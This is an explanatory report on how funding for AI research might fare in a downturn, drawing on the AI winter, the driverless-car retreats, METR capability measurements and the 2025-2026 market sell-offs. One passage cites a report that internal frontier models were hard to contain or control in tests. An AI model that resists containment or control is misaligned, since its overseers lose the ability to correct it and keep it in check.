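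Much of the AI work of the 1980s survived under other names. Oracle and other companies built hand-written rules into their databases. i2 Technologies, founded by a former employee of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, sold factory-planning software that used AI methods and had revenue of $362 million in 1998. Researchers turned to statistical methods, which they often called machine learning or pattern recognition. This renaming makes the AI winter look more severe than it was. By 2010, books mentioned "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, but research on what people now call AI had not fallen by nearly as much.

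One of the abandoned projects had an important successor. DARPA had paid for research on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, and the university continued that research after 1987. In 1995, one of its cars crossed the United States, steering itself for 98% of the distance. Twenty years later, Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon to build driverless taxis.

### The retreat from driverless cars

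Driverless cars are the best modern comparison for frontier AI, because private companies paid for most of the research and the technology improved more slowly than they had promised. In 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in 2019. Both companies missed their deadlines. The cars could handle most journeys but still had difficulty with unusual situations, such as roadworks or a person behaving strangely.

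| Programme | Main backers | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's driverless unit | Uber, Toyota, SoftBank | Reportedly about $2.5 billion spent by 2020 | Passed to Aurora in 2020 |
| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | About $3.6 billion committed in cash and other assets | Closed in 2022 |
| Cruise | General Motors | More than $10 billion spent by 2024 | Robotaxi funding ended in 2024 |
| Waymo | Alphabet | About $27 billion raised from 2020 to February 2026 | Still growing |

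Uber left first. One of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and its driverless unit was costing about $500 million a year when the pandemic cut its taxi bookings by three quarters in the spring of 2020. That December, Uber agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, a driverless vehicle start-up, and invest $400 million in the company in return for a 26% stake. Uber recorded a gain of about $1.6 billion on the deal, based on the value of its new shares, even though it had effectively paid Aurora to take over its research. Aurora used some of that research in its trucks, which began carrying freight in Texas without a driver in 2025.

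Ford announced in October 2022 that the driverless-car company Argo AI would close, and it wrote off $2.7 billion on its investment. Ford was making money and could have afforded to continue, but Argo had failed to attract new investors, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars were still far off. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell immediately, and in 2023 it hired about 550 of Argo's roughly 2,000 former employees to work on that. Argo's founders started a driverless truck company with money from SoftBank.

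General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year in which it made record operating profits. Cruise had lost about $2.7 billion in 2023 on revenue of about $100 million. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors attributed its decision to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It took about $1.1 billion in restructuring charges in 2024 and dismissed about half of Cruise's staff early in 2025. The rest joined its work on driver assistance. In October 2025, General Motors said it would sell a car in 2028 that could drive itself on motorways while the driver looked away.

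Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, went through the same years of slow progress. Analysts at Morgan Stanley valued it at $175 billion in 2018, but a funding round in 2020 implied a value of only about $30 billion. In 2023, Waymo dismissed more than 200 people and stopped developing trucks. Its parent, Alphabet, still kept funding it. The group of experimental businesses that includes Waymo lost more than $4 billion each year from 2019 to 2024.

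Waymo's service then grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. If Alphabet had judged driverless cars by their results in 2022, as Ford did, it would have given up shortly before they began to work at scale. But Alphabet's patience may look wiser in hindsight than it was at the time; Apple reportedly spent more than $10 billion over a decade on a car that it cancelled in 2024.

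### What made funders stop paying

Slow progress rarely ended research by itself. Funders can tolerate disappointing results for a long time while they have spare money and no better use for it. General Motors kept funding Cruise, its self-driving car company, for five years after missing its 2019 launch date, and the American government paid for machine translation research for several years after the technology should have been ready. Cuts usually came when something else changed, such as when Congress restricted ARPA's grants, the pandemic reduced Uber's income, or Cruise lost its permits.

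Sales of Lisp machines, by contrast, collapsed while the technology was still improving, because a cheaper product had become good enough for customers. Even without a plateau in AI as a whole, a frontier developer's sales could collapse in the same way if cheap open-weight models did most of what its customers needed.

Revenue mattered most to companies that had few other sources of funding. Symbolics could not fund its research once product sales fell. Waymo had very little revenue for most of its history but kept its researchers because Google's advertising revenue paid for them. Ford and General Motors could also have funded research from their profits, but they closed their self-driving programmes when driver assistance offered a more attractive alternative.

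Research often moved to a new owner or a new purpose. In 2020 and 2021, Amazon bought the driverless start-up Zoox for about $1.2 billion, less than half its earlier valuation, and Toyota bought Lyft's driverless unit for $550 million. By 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla were among the main American companies still developing robotaxis. Machine translation research also revived at a wealthy company, IBM. Around 1990, researchers there began translating between French and English using statistics from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records, instead of writing rules by hand. Their method became the basis of the translation services of the 2000s.

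These moves preserved much of the knowledge, but they took time and did not save everyone's job. Machine translation took about 20 years to recover in the United States. Driverless cars recovered much faster because Waymo never stopped, so its researchers did not have to start again.

### How today's AI differs

Today's AI has far more customers than any of these technologies had when their funding fell. By 1988, companies had built perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone earns more than 100 times what the whole Lisp machine market was worth in 1986, after adjusting for inflation.

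Current AI is also useful even when it makes mistakes, since a flawed chatbot can still save its user an hour. A robotaxi company, by contrast, saves nothing on wages until it can remove the driver, so a car that handles 99% of situations may earn no more than one that handles 90%. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, developers would keep much of their present revenue for a while, whereas Cruise had almost no revenue.

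This advantage is smaller for the most ambitious uses. Investors are paying partly for the prospect of AI that does whole jobs unsupervised, and a company can't remove the supervisor until errors are very rare. If AI stalled just short of that point, developers might keep their existing customers but lose the growth that investors had based their valuations on. Expert systems that did only part of a professional's job had a similar problem.

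Current AI models are also easier to apply to new subjects than expert systems were. A company that wanted an expert system for tax law had to write a new set of rules, while a lawyer and a programmer can use the same language model. This spreads the cost of research over many kinds of customer and makes it less likely that one disappointing use would cause the whole business to fail.

But frontier AI costs much more to sustain through a bad period. Alphabet's experimental businesses, including Waymo, lost about $4.4 billion in 2024, equal to roughly 4% of the company's $100 billion net profit. Anthropic spent more than twice that amount on research in the first half of 2026. Alphabet could wait several years for Waymo's progress to resume, but few companies could take over a research budget like Anthropic's and wait that long.

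## Has AI progress slowed, and do investors pull back when it seems to?

Frontier AI has not stalled, so no company has yet had to fund a frontier developer through a long stall. The best-known measure of its pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

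In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Progress on this measure has sped up.

A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If a model is equally likely to fail at every step and finishes half of all 27-hour tasks, it will finish 99% of tasks only when they take about 23 minutes or less. Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found some improvement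 on hard-to-score work too, but progress on such work could stall while coding ability continued to improve.

METR has also studied progress from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

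### Claims of a plateau

People have been saying that AI progress has plateaued since at least 2024. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from training larger models on more text had levelled off.

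They had a point, since Orion made little impression when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. One method of improving models was giving smaller returns, but progress continued because developers had already found another, which was to train models to reason through a problem step by step before answering.

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a December 2025 commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, asserted that language models were "hitting a performance plateau" but gave no measurements. METR's estimates at the time of the length of tasks AI models could complete had risen from about an hour in March to nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November, though with a wide margin of error. The commentary argues more convincingly that a plateau would contradict the premise behind some AI investment that capabilities will keep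 growing exponentially.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares research spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Scores rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending supposedly grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence of diminishing returns.

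Percentage points are a misleading measure near the top of a test. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% at the end of 2021. That gain of 16.1 points cut the share of wrong answers from 56.1% to 40%, a reduction of 29%. A gain from 88.7% to 92.3% is only 3.6 points, less than a quarter as large, but it cuts the share of wrong answers from 11.3% to 7.7%, a reduction of 32%.

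MMLU also contains mistakes. Researchers who checked a sample of its questions in 2024 estimated that about 6% had errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct. If so, a model that knew everything would score about 94%, and the successor to a model at 92.3% could gain less than two points, however much better it was. METR added longer tasks to its own tests for much the same reason.

El Louadi's spending figures come mainly from companies that track investment deals, so they probably measure money raised rather than money spent on research. Progress can also become more expensive without slowing, as with computer chips.

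### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public tests cover only the models that developers release. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

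Holding models back for longer before release can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose the time horizon of a developer's best internal model keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but over a year the delay before release grows from three months to nine. The internal horizon grows about tenfold that year, while the public one grows about threefold because outsiders see only six months of progress.

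Developers might also slow the research itself. Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 that the law require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would actually slow progress, but researchers would still know how to go faster and could do so once the wait ended.

The financial effects could resemble those of a true plateau. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so revenue growth may weaken, and investors who can't see the model may assume that research has stopped working. The developer would have good reason to keep paying researchers, including those trying to make the model safe enough to sell, but it might struggle to raise the money. Independent evaluators with inside access could help convince investors that research is still progressing, if developers let them publish enough.

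### Market scares from January 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

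Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips because progress had become cheaper, not because it had plateaued. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from $52.5 billion the year before, and Amazon indicated that it would spend about $100 billion. Both ended up spending more, and Nvidia's shares recovered by the summer.

GPT-5 is a better test of how investors treat disappointing models. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users thought it was only a small improvement. METR measured its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, up from roughly an hour and a half for OpenAI's leading model in April, so the disappointment reflected expectations more than a break in the trend. The Nasdaq set new records in the week after the launch.

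On August 19, the Nasdaq fell 1.5% and Nvidia fell 3.5%, after a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from their generative AI projects and Sam Altman said that investors were overexcited. The MIT group relied on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 executives and a review of 300 public projects, and it studied how companies used AI, not how fast models improved. In October, Alphabet raised its 2025 spending forecast from $85 billion to at least $91 billion, and Meta and Amazon also raised theirs.

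The Nasdaq then fell about 8% between late October and November 20, 2025, as investors worried about valuations and debt. Two days before the low, Google released Gemini 3, which many testers considered the best model available.

In February 2026, shares fell because investors feared that AI would work too well. Citrini Research, a small research firm, published an imaginary account of 2028 in which many well-paid office workers lost their jobs to AI and then defaulted on their mortgages. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1% on the next trading day, when new tariffs were also worrying investors. IBM and the software company Datadog fell, while the grocer Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Economists disputed the scenario, but even investors who believed it had no reason to expect less AI research.

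A larger fall came in July 2026. Subhani (2026), in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*, reports that the Nasdaq was 10% below its June peak at its lowest point on July 29, as hedge funds sold technology shares at an unprecedented pace. Investors worried that capital spending was growing faster than earnings. SpaceX's shares fell after it reported more than $18 billion of capital spending in a quarter, but shares in Amazon and Microsoft, which also spend heavily, rose on strong results.

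Spending forecasts rose after the July sell-off. In August, TrendForce expected the nine big cloud companies to spend $886.7 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. By October, it had raised its 2026 forecast by about 8% and its 2027 forecast by about 15%.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,599.79 on October 6, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The head of the chip maker AMD was still stressing that demand for computing exceeded supply. On October 22, the index fell 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). On October 29, Alphabet's shares had the worst day in their history, falling about 12% according to Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026), after the company reported a larger cash shortfall and pressed on with its spending plans.

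In the midterm elections of November 3, the Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won federal and state races. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The index had made its largest one-day gain in three months on November 4, although Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes that day as a broad technology sell-off. Both accounts can be right, because the hyperscalers' shares held up that day and most of the index is not in technology.

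Prices then partly recovered. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* reports that the Nasdaq rose over the week to November 13, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the centre of a scandal. The closing price for November 13 comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

The following week was the worst of the autumn. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the Nasdaq fell 2.3% that day (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026*, 2026). It lost another 5.3% on November 20 (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). On Monday, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned, and the market had its best day since April 2025. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% that week (KSL, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). News of weak revenue at OpenAI came on December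 4, and the Nasdaq fell 2.4% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 27,600 | – |
| November 5 | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| November 13 | 25,136 | 8.9% |
| November 19 | 23,879 | 13.5% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| November 27 | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

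These closing prices settle most of the disagreements between reports. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) mentions a fall of more than 20% on November 20, but that figure is for the Nasdaq-100, which tracks only the exchange's largest non-financial companies, and the index was down that much for only part of the day. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) compares November 5 with 2020, while Reuters compares it with April 2025. Reuters is right about the Nasdaq, which lost almost 6% on each of two days in April 2025, more than the 5.5% it lost on November 5.

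Croucher calls the Nasdaq's fall in the week to November 20 the steepest since 2020, while NPR puts it just short of that. The index lost 10.0% both that week and in its worst week of April 2025, so the two accounts differ by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the market losing its gains for the week on December 4. This is true of the S&P 500, which closed less than half a point below the previous Friday's close, but the Nasdaq finished the week slightly higher.

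### The causes on offer

High interest rates are a plausible cause, but they don't explain the timing. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which affects what companies pay to borrow, was about 5.3% on the day of the Nasdaq's record and 4.9% on November 20. Yields also fell on the worst days, as investors moved money into bonds. High rates may have gradually hurt companies that depend on loans. Reuters traces the worries about neoclouds to a rise in interest rates late in the summer. By November 5, CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had lost half or more of their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record.

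Companies other than the neoclouds also needed money. Ma reports that in the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Worries about finance would also explain why Alphabet's shares fell, since the bad news was about cash rather than its models.

The elections probably account for much of the fall on November 5. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity they expected America to add in 2028. Chip makers' shares fell much further than Amazon's and Alphabet's that day, as one would expect if investors thought companies would build fewer data centres. Economists at the consultancy Oxford Economics had considered a nationwide pause unlikely even under a Democratic Congress, and expected state and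 local governments to matter more.

Nvidia's crisis added to the market's losses in the week to November 20, but it can't explain most of them. Croucher reports that the Nasdaq's member companies lost more than $4 trillion and that Nvidia fell 23%. Even at Nvidia's early October value of nearly $6 trillion, a 23% fall would be about $1.4 trillion, or a third of the total. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell between 12% and 14% on November 20 alone, though none of them had lost its chief executive and AMD might have gained from Nvidia's trouble.

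Anthropic's flotation was the largest ever, so some investors may have sold other shares to buy into it. Those sales were too small to explain much of the Nasdaq's fall that week. At the final price of $83 a share, the planned offering would have raised about $68 billion, less than 2% of what the Nasdaq's companies lost. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on the first day, fell to $88.30 on the second and closed at $91.88 on November 27. These swings did not affect the money it had raised, because later buyers pay other shareholders, not the company.

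None of these causes requires AI progress to have slowed. The news about OpenAI is closer to evidence of a slowdown. By the end of November its annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Xinhua, citing media reports, links this to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo. A weak American jobs report also worried investors, but it came out hours after Tokyo trading had closed, so the swing was not a reaction to it.

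Even this is poor evidence of a plateau. GPT-6.2 was one of the strongest public models, and customers may have preferred Anthropic's or Google's. Some may not have needed a better model, like the engineer who already gets nearly every batch right. In that case, OpenAI would have a reason to spend less on research even while its models were still improving quickly.

### What companies did with their spending plans

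Coverage of the worst days by Reuters, NPR and Croucher mentions no hyperscaler or frontier developer that cut its capital or research plans. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had all pressed ahead with their plans in late October, and Microsoft had said its capital spending would accelerate. Ma cites projections that these four companies and Oracle will together invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030.

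Some companies became more careful about other companies' projects. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data centres that Nebius and two other suppliers were building for it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Nvidia, which had invested in its customers and backed their loans, said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Either change could leave neoclouds with less money to build, but neither is a cut to Microsoft's or Nvidia's own research. The UBS figure is an estimate of what might happen in 2028, not a company's decision.

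Budgets could still fall. Large companies usually revise their spending plans when they publish quarterly results. Their October plans came before the worst falls in share prices, and most companies would not revise them until late January 2027. After the dot-com crash, research budgets took about two years to fall.

Investors also disagree about whether lower spending would be bad news. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, told the AP that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit and still support the stock market. Ed Yardeni, a market analyst whom Ma quotes, thinks tighter limits on money, electricity and political support are healthy because they make wasteful investment less likely. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, described November's selling as panic and advised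 investors not to join in.

The optimists can cite Nvidia's doubled revenue and how easily Microsoft and SpaceX borrowed in October, while the sceptics can cite OpenAI's sales, which stopped growing for two months in the middle of the boom. Yardeni's argument is also stronger for the hyperscalers than for the neoclouds, whose borrowing costs he has seen rise sharply. If the neoclouds fail, some developers will lose suppliers even if the rest of the market is healthy.

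### What a crash would reveal about capabilities

A fall in share prices is only weak evidence that AI progress has stalled. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has reached a plateau, and that AI shares would fall sharply 60% of the time if it had and 30% of the time if it had not. Out of 100 cases, a sharp fall would come with a plateau in six and without one in 27. After seeing the fall, an investor should therefore put the chance of a plateau at six in 33, or about 18%, which is nearly double the starting figure but still low.

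The numbers are made up, but 30% is not obviously too high. AI shares fell at least six times between January 2025 and December 2026 while models kept improving. Investors sold because AI had become cheaper, because it might take too many jobs, and because data centres cost too much or voters disliked them. Share prices are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing, whether they rise or fall.

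Watching which shares fall may be more useful. If investors came to believe that AI progress had plateaued, shares in companies they expect AI to replace should rise, because the threat would have receded. IBM and Datadog fell in February 2026 when investors feared very capable AI, so belief in a plateau ought to help them. If those companies fell together with chip makers and neoclouds, higher borrowing costs or a weak economy would be a more likely explanation than belief in a plateau. Chip makers' shares are less useful on their own, because they would fall after a plateau, a ban on new data centres or an advance that let developers use fewer chips.

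Market prices are better evidence about financing. The record cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt showed directly that lenders were more worried about being repaid, whatever they thought of the next model. For customer demand, revenue is better evidence, though it can also mislead if a developer is holding back its best models.

A crash could also cause a slowdown that investors later appear to have foreseen. If developers lost funding and cut their experiments, models might improve more slowly a year or two later. Funding would also fall before progress slowed if investors had spotted a plateau early. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the gains from each experiment shrank before budgets did, and most of that evidence is inside the companies.

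## If money became scarce, who would cut research first and who would keep paying?

Some start-ups would have to cut research within months of a financial downturn, while Google could pay its researchers for years without help from investors. The table ranks the main American funders from most to least exposed, assuming investors and lenders stay wary for two or three years and customers' spending stops growing but doesn't collapse.

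| Funder | Main source of money | What would force a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups with little revenue | Venture capital | Failing to raise the next round |
| Neoclouds | Loans secured on chips | Lenders refusing to renew the loans |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors | Investors no longer covering its losses |
| Anthropic | Customers, plus large reserves | Compute contracts using up the reserves |
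| Hyperscalers | Advertising, software, cloud services and shopping | Falling profits while credit is tight |

### From most to least exposed

Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. About $188 billion of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, which left about $112 billion for all other start-ups. A typical start-up raises enough for a year or two, and it may cut research long before that money runs out. For example, a start-up with $200 million that spends $10 million a month can last 20 months, but if its managers expect no new money for 40 months, they have to halve spending now.

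Neoclouds do little AI research of their own, but AI developers would lose research compute if neoclouds failed. Their bonds were already losing value in October 2026. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds fell and that two Australian data centre companies postponed their share sales.

Better chips also reduce the value of a neocloud's collateral. 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, cites an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that the computing performance per dollar of leading AI chips has grown by 49% a year. At that rate, $45 buys as much performance as $100 did two years earlier. A neocloud that had borrowed $70 against $100 of chips and repaid $20 over those two years would still owe $50, more than the chips would be worth.

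OpenAI comes next because customers covered only 38 cents of each dollar it spent in 2025 and its revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026. It also relies on suppliers for funding. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and provide another $105 billion towards a data centre. The $30 billion would cover two years of OpenAI's research at its estimated 2025 rate of spending.

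Circular deals could carry trouble from one funder to the next. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. Companies had put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

Anthropic would probably cut research later than OpenAI because it has large reserves. But if its revenue stopped growing, its contracts could use up those reserves by 2028 or 2029, and any cuts then might be severe.

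The 2022 downturn tested whether hyperscalers would keep funding research when their shares fell. The Nasdaq fell by a third that year, and Meta's shares fell 64%. Meta dismissed about 21,000 people over the following months and cut its capital spending from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, but its research and development expense rose from $35 billion to $38 billion. Its shares recovered within about a year, so Meta didn't face a long slump.

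The hyperscalers have less spare cash now. In mid-2025, the biggest technology companies were spending 60% of their operating cash flow on capital projects, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Most American hyperscalers have since begun spending more than their operations bring in.

The hyperscalers rank last among the companies likely to cut research because they borrow mainly to build data centres. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025, after paying for about $61 billion of research. It could keep all of that research without borrowing if it built fewer data centres. Oracle has far more debt relative to its profits than the other hyperscalers, so it ranks closer to the neoclouds.

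Chinese companies belong at both ends of the ranking. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI research with income from online shopping and games, and DeepSeek's money comes from a hedge fund. Zhipu, a developer that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, depends on investors as heavily as an American start-up does. In the first half of 2025, it had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) and spent about eight times as much on research.

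### Research moves into larger companies

The Great Depression is the clearest case of a financial crisis changing who does research. In the 1920s, independent inventors still received about half of American patents, and many relied on local savings and credit. Thousands of banks then failed. In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2023), Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared how patenting changed after 1929 in harder-hit and less affected places.

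Independent patenting fell further in the harder-hit places and stayed low for years. Patenting by large companies rose, especially among young and inexperienced inventors, who may have had little chance of working alone. The lost patents were mostly of lower quality, so counting patents overstates the damage to invention. But the crisis sped up a lasting shift of invention into large companies.

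AI start-ups could follow the same path, although a local bank failure would not cut them off from funding, because they raise money from investors all over the world. Inflection AI moved in this direction even during the boom. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. In a crash, more start-ups would need a deal like this, and the hyperscalers could choose among them. Researchers might keep their jobs while the number of separate research programmes fell.

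### Which projects would go first

Reasonable evidence suggests that companies cut long-term research before work on their next product. Bell Labs outlived the telecom crash but later gave up basic physics. In 2023, Meta reportedly disbanded a small team that used AI to study proteins, even though its total research spending rose that year. Some of those scientists founded a start-up and raised $142 million, which would have been much harder if venture capital had been scarce.

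It is harder to predict how early companies would cut safety research. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, but kept a separate office for responsible AI. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI much smarter than humans. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when money was plentiful.

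These cases suggest that safety research on future systems is vulnerable, because it resembles other long-term research. Tests and safeguards for a model about to go on sale seem less vulnerable, because a developer that cut them might be unable to release the model and would then earn nothing from the money it had spent on training. This distinction is conjecture, since no frontier developer has yet had to choose between the two kinds of safety work in a severe cash shortage.

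Grants from wealthy donors can disappear faster than company budgets. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $160 million in 2022, partly for AI safety. FTX collapsed that November and the fund's staff resigned, leaving researchers unsure whether promised money would arrive. The same year, Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety, cut its planned grants to global health charities from $500 million to $350 million after its main donors' shares fell.

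Much of the wealth of the next generation of donors is in AI shares. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If a donor has $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% a year, halving the share price reduces the grants from $500 million to $250 million. The donor could avoid this cut by giving 10% instead, or could have limited it by selling some shares earlier. Without such steps, independent safety researchers who rely on these donors might lose their grants just as companies were cutting long-term safety work.

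There is no good precedent for what would happen to the next big training run. According to 冯, the OECD warns that falling confidence could delay or cancel data centres, reducing the compute available for developing AI. A developer might then train a smaller model or wait. But final training runs were a minor part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so cancelling one could save less than cancelling experiments, and it would leave the company without a new product. Developers therefore seem more likely to cut exploratory experiments first, unless the final run needs a data centre that nobody will finance.

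### Would governments pay instead?

Public AI research budgets are far smaller than private ones. The government figures in the table are approximate, date from 2024 and 2025, and leave out classified work.

| Budget | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the first half of 2026 | $19.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 estimate | $15 billion |
| US government, all AI research | $3 billion |
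| National Science Foundation's part of that | $0.7 billion |
| European Commission, AI programmes | $1.1 billion |

If Anthropic and OpenAI each cut research by a third, the US government would have to spend nearly five times as much on AI research as it did before to replace the lost $11.5 billion. A country with a defence budget of around $1 trillion could afford that, but Congress would have to approve it, probably while a weak economy was reducing tax revenue.

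Chatham House expects American developers to turn to defence and national security contracts after a crash. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. That amount would pay for less than four days of Anthropic's research at its 2026 rate. Larger contracts might follow, but the military would buy tools for its own needs, and developers might spend much of the money adapting existing models.

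Some proposals would help developers borrow. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. A guarantee that lowered the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 10% to 5% would save the borrower $500 million a year. The borrower could spend the saving on research, but the government could not be sure that it would.

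Intel cut research spending despite a government rescue. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about a tenth of the chip maker for $8.9 billion. Intel's research spending still fell from $16.5 billion in 2024 to about $14 billion in 2025, because the company was losing money and had already decided to shrink.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the railway manias, expects the Federal Reserve to inject large amounts of cash into the financial system if the AI bubble bursts. That could make credit available again, probably benefiting the hyperscalers before any start-up. Gita Gopinath, a former IMF chief economist also cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is less confident in America's ability to respond because of record government debt, a weaker dollar and political pressure on the Federal Reserve. She estimates that a crash on the scale of 2000 would cost American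 households more than $20 trillion in wealth and foreign investors $15 trillion.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, have enough money to make a difference. Funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi already own shares in frontier developers. Such funds do sometimes buy in a crisis, but they may be warier now. In 2007, Abu Dhabi's main fund put $7.5 billion into the American bank Citigroup, whose shares then lost most of their value. The Gulf funds may also have less to spend. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's forecast depends on oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resuming by March. If they don't, Gulf governments may need the money at home.

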